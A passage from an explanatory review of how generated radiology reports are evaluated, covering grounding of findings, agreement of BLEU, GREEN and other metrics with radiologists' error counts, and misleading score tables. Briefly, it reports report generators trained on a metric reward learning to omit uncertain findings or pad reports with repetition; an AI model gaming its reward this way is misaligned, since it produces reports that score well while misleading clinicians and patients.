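*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model from the same group that takes a finding and an X-ray and predicts whether the finding is real and where it is. The group made over 27 million training pairs, mostly false ones, by reversing findings, moving them to other places or replacing them. The model told real findings from false ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on four datasets, and the boxes it predicted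 for their locations had a mean IoU of 0.49 to 0.57 with the correct ones.

The model needs no reference report, so a hospital could use it to check new drafts. Its average error scores for seven report-writing systems agreed almost perfectly with scores based on the correct answers (a concordance of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). Averages can agree this well even when the model misjudges many individual findings, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The model also can't yet detect findings that a report leaves out.

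### Locating findings in CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of slices, so evaluators replace the box with a mask, which marks every small volume element that belongs to the finding. *EviGround-CT* (Li, Ni and Li, 2026) checks generated chest CT reports this way. A program picks out the sentences that report an abnormality, and a separate model draws a mask for each sentence. A finding counts as supported if its mask and a reference mask of the same category have an IoU of at least 0.10 or centers within 30 mm of each other.

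Their system's reports contained 137 findings that the method could check, and 50 of them (36.5%) had support. The count rose to 61 with a looser rule and fell to 35 with a stricter one. It was 36 under the standard rule when the mask-drawing model received only the category of the finding, such as "nodule", instead of the full sentence. The reports were the same each time, so the count depends on the checking model and the threshold as well as the reports.

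Li, Ni and Li also warn that the reference masks don't cover every abnormality in the scans, so a finding without a matching mask is not necessarily false. The same system scored higher than its two competitors on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr, but those scores did not reveal that nearly two-thirds of its checkable findings lacked a matching mask.

A program could also check a stated size by measuring a good mask. *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) tested this with a system called LocusCT on 78 findings, all from sentences in abdominal CT reports that included a measurement. A radiologist judged that 63 of the masks were at least in the right place, but only 49 were good enough to measure from, directly or after minor edits. For now, automatic checks seem more realistic for place than for size.

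### Too few boxes, and findings without edges

Boxes and masks take radiologists' time, and few datasets have them. For *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024), 14 radiologists drew boxes around the abnormal findings on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The dataset has 4,555 exams, about a fiftieth of the number in MIMIC-CXR, and 1,456 of them are normal and have no boxes. *ReXGroundingCT* (Baharoon, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has masks for 3,142 chest CT scans, but only 100 are in the test set. Overlap with training data can leave even fewer exams for testing. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) reports RadFact's box scores on only 38 PadChest-GR exams, because one of the systems it compared had already trained on others in the test set.

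Radiologists also draw different boxes for the same finding. PadChest-GR has a second reader's boxes for 5,242 findings, and their median IoU with the official ones is 0.530, about the same as for the box shifted by 3 units in the example. For some lung patterns, one radiologist drew many small boxes and another drew a single large one. An IoU threshold of 0.6 would reject more than half of the second reader's boxes, so evaluators need lenient thresholds.

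They can also be too lenient. *Decouple and Reason* (2026), a study of CT masks, counts a finding as a hit when its Dice score is at least 0.1. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In the example, a box shifted by 9 of its 10 units would score exactly 0.1 and count as a hit.

Some findings have no clear boundary to draw a box around. Coelho de Castro and colleagues told their radiologists not to draw boxes for diffuse findings that would cover more than half the image, and 11.7% of the 7,037 abnormal findings have no box. Edema spread through both lungs would often be among them. If a system reports it in the left lung only, a score based on boxes can't detect the error because there is no reference box, but comparing the generated text with the reference text would catch it.

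In ReXGroundingCT, 21% of the findings are not confined to one spot. *State-of-the-Art Text-Prompted Medical Segmentation Models Struggle to Ground Chest CT Findings* (2025) reports that existing models did particularly badly on these findings, and that further training on free-text descriptions helped only a little.

Thin findings are also hard to locate. *RadPRISM* (2026) gives one model's mean IoU with the correct regions on chest X-rays as 0.455 for an enlarged heart, 0.232 for a pleural effusion and 0.034 for a pneumothorax. A pneumothorax often appears only as a narrow rim of air along the chest wall, so a small shift in the predicted region removes most of the overlap. If an evaluator used such a model to check where a report places its findings, the check would be least reliable for pneumothorax, which may need a chest tube. For that finding, comparing the side stated in the generated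 and reference texts is probably still safer.

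## Comparing scores with radiologists' error counts

Planting a known error in a report shows how a score reacts to that one change, but not whether the score ranks ordinary reports as a radiologist would. In a direct test, radiologists count the errors in a set of candidate reports, a metric scores the same reports, and researchers compare the two rankings. Depending on the reports, BLEU's agreement with radiologists ranges from about 0.5 to slightly below zero.

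### Kendall's tau for four reports

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the candidate with fewer errors has the higher score in each pair. The table shows tau for four versions of the example report. The last version is new and combines version 6's missed effusion and invented fracture with version 7's false pneumothorax. The error counts are those a radiologist would plausibly give.

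| Candidate | Errors | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| version 2, "tiny" for "small" | 0 | 0.769 |
| version 3, wrong side | 1 | 0.827 |
| version 6, omission and false finding | 2 | 0.710 |
| version 6 plus the false pneumothorax | 3 | 0.424 |

Four reports make six pairs. BLEU-4 ranks five of them correctly. It gets the other wrong by scoring the report with the wrong side above the one with the harmless "tiny". Tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so it is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

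Now replace version 2 with version 1, the correct report in reverse order. It has no errors either, but its BLEU-4 is 0.424, exactly the same as that of the report with three errors. BLEU-4 now gets three pairs right and two wrong, and ties on the sixth. Studies of radiology reports mostly use a variant called tau-b, which allows for ties:

> tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − E) × (N − S))

C is the number of correctly ordered pairs, D the number of wrongly ordered pairs, N the number of all pairs, E the number with equal error counts and S the number with equal scores. Here tau is (3 − 2) / √(6 × 5), or 0.18. It dropped from 0.67 only because the correct candidate's statements are in a different order, since the error counts have not changed.

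Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2. A tau of 0.5 means the metric orders 75% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0 means 50%, the same as guessing.

### ReXVal: 200 reports and six radiologists

Most later papers repeat the ReXVal comparison, whose six error types are now standard. For ReXVal, Yu and colleagues drew 50 exams at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and used only the impression of each report. They wanted candidates that were only partly wrong, because a radiologist can't sensibly count errors in a report that describes a completely different chest.

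So they searched the reports of 185,538 other exams for the one that scored highest against each reference, and did this once for each of four metrics: BLEU-2, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity, which compares the labels that CheXbert assigns to the two reports. Every reference therefore has four candidates, all of which radiologists wrote about other patients. Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in all 200, with the four candidates in shuffled order. Yu and colleagues averaged the six counts and, in an early version of their analysis, found these values of tau:

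| Metric | All errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

BLEU did about as well as RadGraph F1, which Yu and colleagues designed for radiology. BLEU put roughly 73% of pairs in the right order, and BERTScore put 75%.

These gaps are too small to rank the four metrics. Yu and colleagues gave BLEU a 95% confidence interval of 0.456 to 0.462, which is very narrow for 50 exams. They resampled the exams 1,000 times, and the interval is about as wide as one would expect for the average of those 1,000 results, so it probably doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having only 50 exams. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported an interval of 0.25 to 0.43 for BLEU on the same 200 reports, about 30 times as wide.

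The reports selected using BLEU, from a pool of more than 185,000, contained an average of 0.807 false findings each, compared with 0.477 for those selected using BERTScore and 0.427 for those selected using RadGraph. For clinically significant false findings, the averages were 0.607, 0.363 and 0.300. The BLEU selections therefore had about twice as many false findings as the RadGraph selections.

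BLEU did better than CheXbert similarity on location, with an average of 0.113 location errors per selected report against 0.227, presumably because CheXbert ignores location. The significance tests for these comparisons treated each radiologist's count as an independent observation, although all six had read the same reports, so the tests overstate the certainty of the differences. The gap in false findings is large enough that it probably holds anyway.

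### What counts in BLEU's favor

Yu and colleagues also scored five report-writing systems against a baseline that gives each patient a random report from the training set. Any system that looks at the X-ray should beat that baseline. All five systems did on BLEU and RadGraph F1, but not all of them did on BERTScore or CheXbert similarity, even though BERTScore had agreed best with the radiologists.

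This is evidence for BLEU, but it is fairly weak. A random report may describe a rare disease in unusual words, whereas a trained system mostly writes common sentences, which share more words with the average reference. A system that wrote the same ordinary report for every patient would probably pass the test too.

The result nevertheless gave BLEU a place in RadCliQ, Yu and colleagues' composite metric. RadCliQ predicts how many errors radiologists would count. In the early version it was a linear regression on two scores, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

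> predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

The regression predicts 1.642 errors for a report with average BLEU and RadGraph F1 scores, and 0.557 for a report one standard deviation above average on both. BLEU's weight is slightly larger than RadGraph F1's, so for these reports BLEU carried information that RadGraph F1 lacked. The composite's tau was 0.522, higher than that of any single metric. However, Yu and colleagues fitted the regression to the same 200 reports, and a formula usually performs better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

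The published 2023 version of RadCliQ instead combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, according to Xu and colleagues. *ReXrank* (2024), the paper behind that public ranking, lists the same four components for the official software. RadCliQ scores therefore still depend partly on BLEU. On ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues report 0.61 for the later version, RadCliQ-v1.

### Why BLEU gets 0.13 or 0.52 on the same reports

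Later papers rarely reproduce BLEU's 0.459, partly because they use a different variant. Yu and colleagues used BLEU-2, but *ReFINE* (2024) and Dawidowicz and colleagues both list a tau of 0.345 for BLEU-4 on ReXVal. Ostmeier and colleagues list 0.35 for "BLEU", so they presumably used BLEU-4 as well. Impressions are short, and many candidates share no four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU-2 can still distinguish these candidates, but BLEU-4 has little overlap to measure.

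The choice of candidates matters even more. Baharoon and colleagues split the 200 reports by the metric that had picked them and compared each group of 50 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors:

| Candidates picked by | BLEU | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

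BLEU's tau ranges from 0.13 to 0.52 with the same references, radiologists and formula. Part of the spread is chance, since 50 reports is a small sample, and the interval for the 0.52 alone runs from 0.34 to 0.68. But a likely reason tau is lower for reports selected with RadGraph F1 is that they share the reference's clinical terms, though not necessarily its wording, so BLEU mostly measures how each radiologist phrased the report.

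BLEU's good result on its own picks may depend more on the references than on the candidates. If a reference is the most common impression, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", the training set contains exact copies of it, so BLEU's pick scores 1 and has no errors. If a reference describes three unusual findings, no other patient's report matches it, so even the best pick scores low and has several errors. BLEU then agrees with the radiologists because it separates simple cases from complicated ones.

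This happens because ReXVal's tau is pooled: it compares candidates for different patients as well as candidates for the same one. For example, suppose a patient with a normal chest has candidates with 0 errors and 1 error, which score 0.9 and 0.8, and a very ill patient has candidates with 3 and 4 errors, which score 0.2 and 0.3. Across both patients, the metric orders five of the six pairs correctly, which gives a tau of 0.67. Counting only pairs from the same patient, it orders one correctly and one incorrectly, which gives a tau of 0. The within-patient tau is the relevant one for choosing between two systems, because the choice depends on which system describes the same patient better.

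*RaTEScore* makes the related objection that ReXVal counts errors without regard to report length, so one error in a single sentence weighs as much as one error in twenty sentences. The paper suggests dividing the number of errors by the number the report could have contained.

### Three newer sets of reports

Other groups have since collected radiologists' error counts on different kinds of candidates. Corbière and colleagues compared the results when they introduced RadMatch, which uses a language model to match the findings of two reports. In the table, the ReXVal column uses all errors and the others use only significant errors. CRIMSON, like GREEN, is an LLM judge.

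| Metric | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
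| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |

ROUGE-L nearly equals RadGraph F1 on ReXVal but drops almost to zero on two of the three newer sets. RadCliQ, which Yu and colleagues fitted to radiologists' error counts, does the same. Ostmeier and colleagues had warned that new metrics might overfit to ReXVal, and their own GREEN fell from 0.63 on ReXVal to 0.18 on RadEvalExpert. High figures on ReXVal alone, such as 0.718 for VLScore and 0.751 for ReFINE, should therefore be checked on a second dataset. RadMatch's lead was reported by its own developers, although they tested it on three sets that others had built.

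The table has no row for METEOR or CIDEr. Yu and colleagues left both out, along with ROUGE, and listed that as a limitation.

#### RadEvalExpert

Xu and colleagues built RadEvalExpert from the output of real systems. Its 208 references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions) come from three chest X-ray datasets. Three systems, CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and the CheXpert-Plus model, each wrote a candidate for every reference, for a total of 624. Board-certified radiologists marked the six ReXVal error types, plus a seventh for badly written reports.

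BLEU's pooled tau of −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. This is not very surprising, because real systems score so low on BLEU that the ranking depends mostly on whether a candidate happens to repeat one of the radiologist's phrases.

BLEU looks better when Xu and colleagues compare only candidates for the same patient. Its tau is then 0.153 (interval 0.029 to 0.273), third behind GREEN at 0.195 and BERTScore at 0.160. On this evidence, BLEU is a little better than guessing and not far behind an LLM judge.

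But this figure is based on only 89 of the 208 references. The calculation keeps a reference only if the metric gives its three candidates different scores, and BLEU presumably gave many candidates zero. GREEN's figure is based on 159 references. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the comparison, BLEU got 0.12, GREEN 0.21 and RadMatch 0.47. RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on significant errors shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when they compared only pairs from the same patient and used the same references for both metrics, so pooling can make a newer metric look better too.

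Xu and colleagues also compared scores with the count of each error type. For wrong locations, the three best metrics were BERTScore, a variant of it trained on radiology reports, and ROUGE, with values of 0.068, 0.040 and 0.018. For wrong severity, BLEU came second with 0.001. None of these values differs from zero by more than chance would explain, so the comparison does not show that any metric in the package, clinical or otherwise, tracks those two errors. Some metrics tracked omissions better. CheXbert and SRR-BERT, which compare lists of conditions, reached 0.50 and 0.51, and GREEN reached 0.25.

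#### RadPref

Baharoon and colleagues built RadPref from 100 references in ReXGradient-160K, a collection of chest X-ray reports from 79 American medical sites, with two candidates for each reference. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference) and marked its false findings, missing findings and attribute errors.

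Baharoon and colleagues describe several sources for the candidates: reports generated by the model MedGemma, random reports, similar reports from other patients, and references edited by a language model. Corbière and colleagues found that every pair in the released data consists of one MedGemma report and one report written by a GPT model.

This difference affects how to interpret BLEU's 0.30 and ROUGE-L's 0.39. If the GPT reports are edited references, they keep much of the radiologist's wording and probably contain fewer errors than a report MedGemma wrote from the image. Some of a word-overlap score's agreement with the error counts would then come from scoring edited references above generated reports. That agreement would not carry over to real systems, which never start from the reference.

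The same paper includes a smaller test, RadJudge, with 30 cases in which three radiologists had to agree on the right ranking of the candidates. ROUGE-L ranked 2 of the 30 cases correctly, BLEU 4 and GREEN 10. Neither ROUGE-L nor BLEU ranked any of the three cases about location correctly. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, but its developers wrote the cases around the principles they had built into it, so this is not an independent result. The other metrics' failures are more informative, although the cases were designed to be tricky and so exaggerate how often these metrics would fail on ordinary reports.

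#### MetricEval-BodyCT

The first three sets contain only chest X-ray reports. Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT from 100 CT reports, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis, from several American centers. A language model rewrote each report three times and inserted between zero and seven errors in each copy. Two radiologists from a group of four then read each of the 300 rewritten reports without knowing what the model had inserted.

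The radiologists noticed most of the planted errors. They marked an average of 0.1 errors in copies with no planted errors (three in 32 readings, none significant), 1.3 in copies with one or two, 2.7 in copies with three or four, and 4.2 in copies with five to seven. A ranking by the number of planted errors agreed with the radiologists' total counts at 0.70, about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other (0.69). Experts can therefore see the differences in quality between the candidates.

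BLEU had almost no correlation with the radiologists' error counts or rankings. Its tau was 0.02 for all errors, 0.01 for significant errors and −0.02 for the radiologists' ranking of each patient's three candidates by faithfulness to the reference. The corresponding values for ROUGE-L were 0.07, 0.06 and 0.03.

### Same style, different errors

This is because the language model rewrote each report in one of about ten styles, such as terse or itemized, and used the same style for all three copies. Corbière and colleagues also balanced style and length across the error levels. So a copy with six errors was no more likely than a copy with none to be terse, long or far from the radiologist's phrasing.

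Word overlap depends heavily on style and very little on a single error. By the formula for one changed word in the middle of a report, writing "left" for "right" in a 300-word report lowers BLEU-4 by 0.008. Rewording a correct description can lower the score much more, as it did for the normal reports in Dawidowicz and colleagues' test. When candidates from 100 patients are ranked together, the style of each patient's candidates decides most of the order, and in this set style is unrelated to errors.

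In ReXVal, when a radiologist's report on another patient shares phrases with the reference, it is usually because the two describe similar findings. If only one of them mentions "bibasilar atelectasis" (partial collapse at the bottom of both lungs), they differ in both wording and content. BLEU scores can therefore correlate with error counts even though BLEU doesn't detect the errors.

The pooled comparison on MetricEval-BodyCT therefore puts BLEU at a disadvantage. Among the three copies of one report, more errors usually mean more changed words, so BLEU might order those copies better than its pooled tau suggests. BLEU-4 ordered Yang and colleagues' increasingly wrong copies better than chance, which gives this some support. BLEU's near-zero result for the faithfulness ranking is also pooled, so it does not settle how well BLEU orders copies of the same report.

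A test that removes style differences is close to a comparison developers make all the time. Two versions of the same model, trained on the same reports, write in much the same style, and the developer wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes. The test could still seem artificial because other systems differ in style, but in those cases BLEU gives a higher score to the system that sounds more like the hospital that wrote the references.

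Clinical metrics also did poorly on these CT reports, with RadGraph F1 reaching only 0.10 and GREEN 0.16. GREEN's released model was trained for this task mainly on chest X-ray reports, which probably explains some of its drop.

### Disputed reports on chest CT

In CTest-Metric, Sharma and colleagues paired one image encoder with seven language models to make seven report-writing systems. They ran the systems on chest CT scans and scored the reports with eight metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. For each system, they picked the 25 patients whose normalized scores varied most across the metrics. Clinical experts then rated these 175 reports.

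| Metric | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.53 |
| BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| CRG | negative |

These are Spearman correlations, which also measure agreement between rankings but are usually higher than Kendall's tau. *ReFINE* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.475 and a tau of 0.345 for BLEU-4 on ReXVal. By that ratio, Spearman correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 correspond to a tau of roughly 0.2 to 0.25.

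Choosing disputed cases makes sense for learning which metric to trust when they conflict, and GREEN is clearly the better guide there. But this choice also exaggerates the gap between the metrics. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore largely agree with each other, so in many disputed cases those four probably disagree with the clinical metrics. On reports where all eight metrics agree, BLEU would do as well as GREEN.

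In the same paper's rephrasing test, the text-based scores lost up to 49%, which suggests why they do badly here. RadGraph F1 was even less stable, with changes between −42% and +69% depending on the system. GREEN and CRG changed least. CRG compares lists of abnormalities, so rewording hardly affects it, yet it ranked the disputed reports in the opposite direction from the experts. A metric needs to be stable under rewording, but a stable metric can still be useless for ranking reports, as CRG was here.

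In Sharma and colleagues' test with planted errors, GREEN fell by 0.08 for one error, 0.13 for two and 0.61 for several, while RadGraph F1 fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40. So GREEN separates a report with several errors from a perfect one very well, even though it barely reacts to a single error. A correlation with expert ratings can hide this weakness because it mostly depends on the larger differences between reports.

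The evidence for every metric in the table is limited. Two reviewers supplied the ratings, with a second opinion only on ambiguous cases, and all the scans came from one dataset.

### When radiologists disagree

All of these comparisons treat radiologists' error counts as the standard, but the counts also differ between radiologists. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the six ReXVal radiologists in pairs and found an average difference of 0.83 significant errors per report, ranging from 0.50 to 1.37 across pairs.

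Some of that difference does not affect tau. If one radiologist counts one more error than another in every report, the ranking of the reports stays the same. Tau falls when radiologists disagree about which reports are worse. Li and colleagues calculated how well the six radiologists' counts correlated for each error type, again in pairs. The averages ran from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant errors. Many of these counts are probably zero, which makes correlations unstable, but the figures for insignificant errors are so low that the counts give a metric almost no consistent ranking to match. This may be why no metric in Xu and colleagues' comparison tracked insignificant errors.

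Radiologists agree more on whether something is an error than on whether the error is significant. On MetricEval-BodyCT, their agreement was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. On RadPref, it was 0.89 and 0.77.

This disagreement limits how closely any metric can match radiologists' counts. Suppose each radiologist's count is a judgment all radiologists share plus some personal noise, and two radiologists' counts correlate at 0.40. A metric that reproduced the shared judgment perfectly would then correlate with either count at √0.40, or 0.63. This calculation is exact for ordinary (Pearson) correlation and only a rough guide for tau. RadMatch can therefore reach 0.45 where radiologists reach 0.40 with each other without being better than a radiologist, because the radiologists' figure compares two noisy counts.

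Averaging several radiologists' error counts removes some of the noise. If individual radiologists' counts again correlate at 0.40, a perfect metric would correlate at about 0.89 with the average of six. ReXVal uses such an average, whereas Corbière and colleagues compared each metric with the two CT radiologists separately and averaged the results. A tau of 0.35 would therefore not mean the same thing on both sets.

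Even the human benchmark for a single dataset can be unclear. The text of Ostmeier and colleagues' paper puts agreement among the ReXVal radiologists between 0.41 and 0.64, but its results table gives 0.81. GREEN's 0.63 is comparable to the radiologists' agreement by the first estimate and well below it by the second. BLEU's 0.35 is below both.

Ostmeier and colleagues also showed two radiologists 100 chest X-rays, each with two machine-written reports, and asked which report they preferred. They dropped the cases on which the radiologists disagreed. GREEN scored the preferred report higher in 62% of the remaining cases, with an interval of 49% to 75%. Guessing would give 50%, so even without the disputed cases, the sample was too small to show that GREEN did better than chance.

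Noise in the radiologists' counts cannot explain BLEU's results on CT, though, because it lowers the figures for all metrics in the same comparison. The CT radiologists agreed with each other at 0.69 on the total number of errors. Against the same counts, RadMatch reached 0.53, CRIMSON 0.44 and BLEU 0.02.

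## Reading a published table of scores

BLEU scores often correlate only weakly with radiologists' error counts, yet papers still rank new systems in tables by word overlap. Such a table can be informative only if the reader knows roughly what a system that did not use the image would have scored.

### Who still ranks by word overlap

*A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* covers 100 papers from 2021 to 2024. Of these, 90 used BLEU, 81 ROUGE-L, 63 METEOR and 41 CIDEr.

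Papers published since the survey still report these scores. *DiffVP* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that writes chest CT reports by comparing the patient's scan with a normal one. The abstract reports that the system raises the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 by 10.98 points on one dataset and 4.36 on another, but gives a clinical score for only one of the two. EviGround-CT and the 2026 paper on low-quality X-rays also list BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, though next to clinical measures. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) write in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* that they keep the older scores for consistency with earlier literature and that readers should treat them only as context.

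Competitions have moved further from word overlap. ImageCLEF's yearly contest in captioning medical images used six metrics in 2025. *AI Stat Lab* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes them in an account of the team's third-place finish. Only ROUGE-1 counts shared words directly. It is one of four "relevance" metrics, and the overall score is the average of relevance and factuality. If the four count equally, ROUGE-1 makes up an eighth of the overall score.

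The wording still mattered to the contestants. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 merge six draft captions into one, and one of their prompts asked for phrasing that "maximizes token overlap". The contest also replaced every number with the word "number" before computing the relevance metrics, so captions that differ only in giving a mass as 8 cm or 3 cm get the same result on that half of the score.

### High scores from formulaic reports

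Most sentences in most reports describe normal findings, and radiologists reuse these sentences. Corbière and colleagues found that 1,136 of the 62,101 normal training reports in MIMIC-CXR have the same findings section, word for word. In CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, 955 of 2,198 normal training reports belong to a single group of similarly worded reports.

A system can learn these sentences long before it learns to interpret an image. Li, Liu and colleagues' system already had a high BLEU-4 score when it was still writing the same report for every patient. At that point, the BLEU-4 column alone would have suggested that training was going well.

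Fully trained systems can have a milder form of the same problem. Corbière and colleagues ran ten systems on abdominal scans from the Merlin-CT dataset. One of them, also named Merlin, had been trained on reports from that dataset. It had the third-highest ROUGE-L, but it reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 86% of the exams in which the radiologist had described a prostate. CT-CHAT, a system for chest scans, reported atelectasis (partial lung collapse) in 57% of the patients who had it according to the reference and in 49% of the others. Its reports of atelectasis were mostly guesses that followed patterns in the training reports.

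Developers can make this worse by training on the score itself. The system writes a report, a program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring wordings more likely. The example report shows what such a system would learn. Suppose it is unsure whether an X-ray shows the small left effusion, and the radiologist wrote either the full twelve words or the nine-word report without the effusion:

| System's report | BLEU-4 if there is no effusion | BLEU-4 if there is one |
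|---|---|---|
| leaves out the effusion | 1.000 | 0.717 |
| includes the effusion | 0.710 | 1.000 |

If the probability of an effusion is q, a description that omits it scores (1 − q) + 0.717q on average, and one that includes it scores 0.710(1 − q) + q. The two are equal at q = 0.51, and below that the system scores higher by calling the chest normal. If it also can't tell which side the effusion is on, the chance of naming the wrong side raises the threshold to about 0.6. Each further detail the system is unsure of raises it again.

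The threshold does not depend on how dangerous the finding is. For "no pneumothorax" against "large pneumothorax", the BLEU-4 loss is the same in both directions, so a system trained this way would do best to write "no pneumothorax" until a large one was more likely than not. A doctor would want to know at a much lower probability. ROUGE-L and plain CIDEr are also symmetric, so their threshold is 50% too. With the 2005 version of METEOR, which favors recall, the threshold is about 12% for the effusion. That happens to be closer to what a cautious radiologist might choose, but it comes from ratings of translated sentences.

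Newer metrics can also reward repetition. Corbière and colleagues cite CheXalign, a project that used GREEN, the LLM judge, as a training reward. The reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. BLEU is less vulnerable to repetition. Writing the example reference out twice lowers its BLEU-4 from 1 to 0.46, while its score on the 2005 version of METEOR would still be 0.91.

### Low scores for correct reports

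Dawidowicz and colleagues paired 207 normal reports with an equivalent standard report, and the pairs averaged only 0.15 on BLEU-4. This is close to the 0.103 to 0.126 that systems scored in Tanida and colleagues' comparison. The two sets of test reports differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two systems can differ by 0.02 while both score in the range that a correct report in different words would also get.

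Several other metrics also scored the same pairs too low. RadGraph F1 averaged 0.23, BERTScore 0.51 and CheXbert similarity 0.63. Only CheXpert, at 0.91, and Dawidowicz and colleagues' own VLScore, at 0.85, rated the two texts as nearly equivalent.

A correct answer can score zero. Mall and colleagues give an example in which the reference describes wear in the neck (slipped vertebrae, narrowed discs and worn joints) over several sentences. MedGemma-27B answered "Cervical spondylosis", the name for that condition, and a clinician accepted the answer. It scored zero on BLEU and ROUGE-L because it shares no word with the reference. The same model's answer for another image, that nothing could be determined, also scored zero. The neck example is an extreme case because its reference reads more like a teaching note than a report.

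Their chest X-ray example is more typical. The reference lists an area of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) at the right base, a small right effusion and old rib fractures. One candidate report included all three findings, and the clinician accepted it although it added a left effusion. The clinician rejected the other report, which listed no effusion and described the bones as unremarkable. BLEU was 0.054 for the accepted report and 0.048 for the rejected one, and ROUGE-L was 0.199 and 0.187.

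### House style and hospital

Radiologists at the same hospital tend to write alike, so a system's score depends partly on which hospital the references come from. Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *ReXamine-Global*, using 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, keeping the content, and then added a few errors to simulate the output of a system trained on MIMIC-CXR.

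They scored each candidate twice, once against the radiologist's original report and once against the restyled one. The two references were meant to have the same content, and a clinical expert checked ten of the rewrites. Two physicians counted the errors.

| Hospital | BLEU-2, original reference | BLEU-2, restyled reference | Errors per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 0.25 | 0.69 | 3.15 |
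| United States | 0.24 | 0.74 | 4.05 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.70 | 3.48 |
| Germany | 0.20 | 0.69 | 3.65 |
| Taiwan | 0.17 | 0.72 | 3.60 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.13 | 0.70 | 2.38 |

Restyling the reference raises BLEU-2 roughly threefold or more, although the candidate and its errors stay the same. The differences between hospitals also nearly vanish, so they were mostly differences in style. With the original references, the Saudi reports have the lowest BLEU-2 but the fewest errors, so a reader who looked only at BLEU would wrongly conclude that the system did worst there.

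Within each hospital, too, candidates with more errors tended to have higher BLEU-2 scores. The rank correlation was in the wrong direction at all six hospitals, from −0.20 to −0.48 with the original references and from −0.06 to −0.34 with the restyled ones. The likely reason is that a longer, more detailed reference leaves more room for errors and also provides more text to match. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the reference is a single sentence, and the candidate has one error and a BLEU-2 of 0.09. In another, the reference describes several tubes and drains, and the candidate has six errors and a BLEU-2 of 0.42. The exact correlations are uncertain because the sample is small and each physician read different reports, but there is no sign that BLEU-2 tracked errors at any hospital.

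Of the seven metrics tested, only the one that used GPT-4 to compare the reports line by line gave similar scores with both sets of references. BERTScore, CheXbert similarity, RadGraph F1 and both versions of RadCliQ gave significantly better scores with the restyled references at every hospital.

A table of scores can mislead when it compares systems with different training data. Corbière and colleagues tested ten systems on AMOS-MM, a set of abdominal CT scans. HoloCT-8B and HoloCT-4B had ROUGE-L scores of 0.334 and 0.320, and none of the other eight exceeded 0.165. But the HoloCT systems had trained on 315 of the 399 test exams. They averaged 3.65 and 3.49 clinically significant errors per report, while NV-Reason-CT averaged 2.79 with a ROUGE-L of 0.158.

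### Copied rows and convenient columns

Li, Liu and colleagues' results show two more things to check in a table of scores. Their table for the Indiana University X-rays takes the competitors' scores from earlier papers, so nobody can be sure that all the rows used the same settings and test reports. The ranking also depends on the metric. Their own system comes first of six on CIDEr, by 30.6 to 30.4, fourth on BLEU-4 and last on ROUGE-L. They describe it as better than four of the other five systems, which is true only on CIDEr, the metric they had chosen as their main one.

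They also report the same system on two Chinese datasets. Its BLEU-4 is 52.3 on chest X-rays (CX-CHR), 57.0 on CT images (COV-CTR) and 12.5 on the Indiana X-rays. Its CIDEr on these datasets, in the same order, is 324.5, 68.4 and 30.6. Changing the dataset changes the scores far more than any improvement to the system does, and the two metrics order the datasets differently from easiest to hardest.

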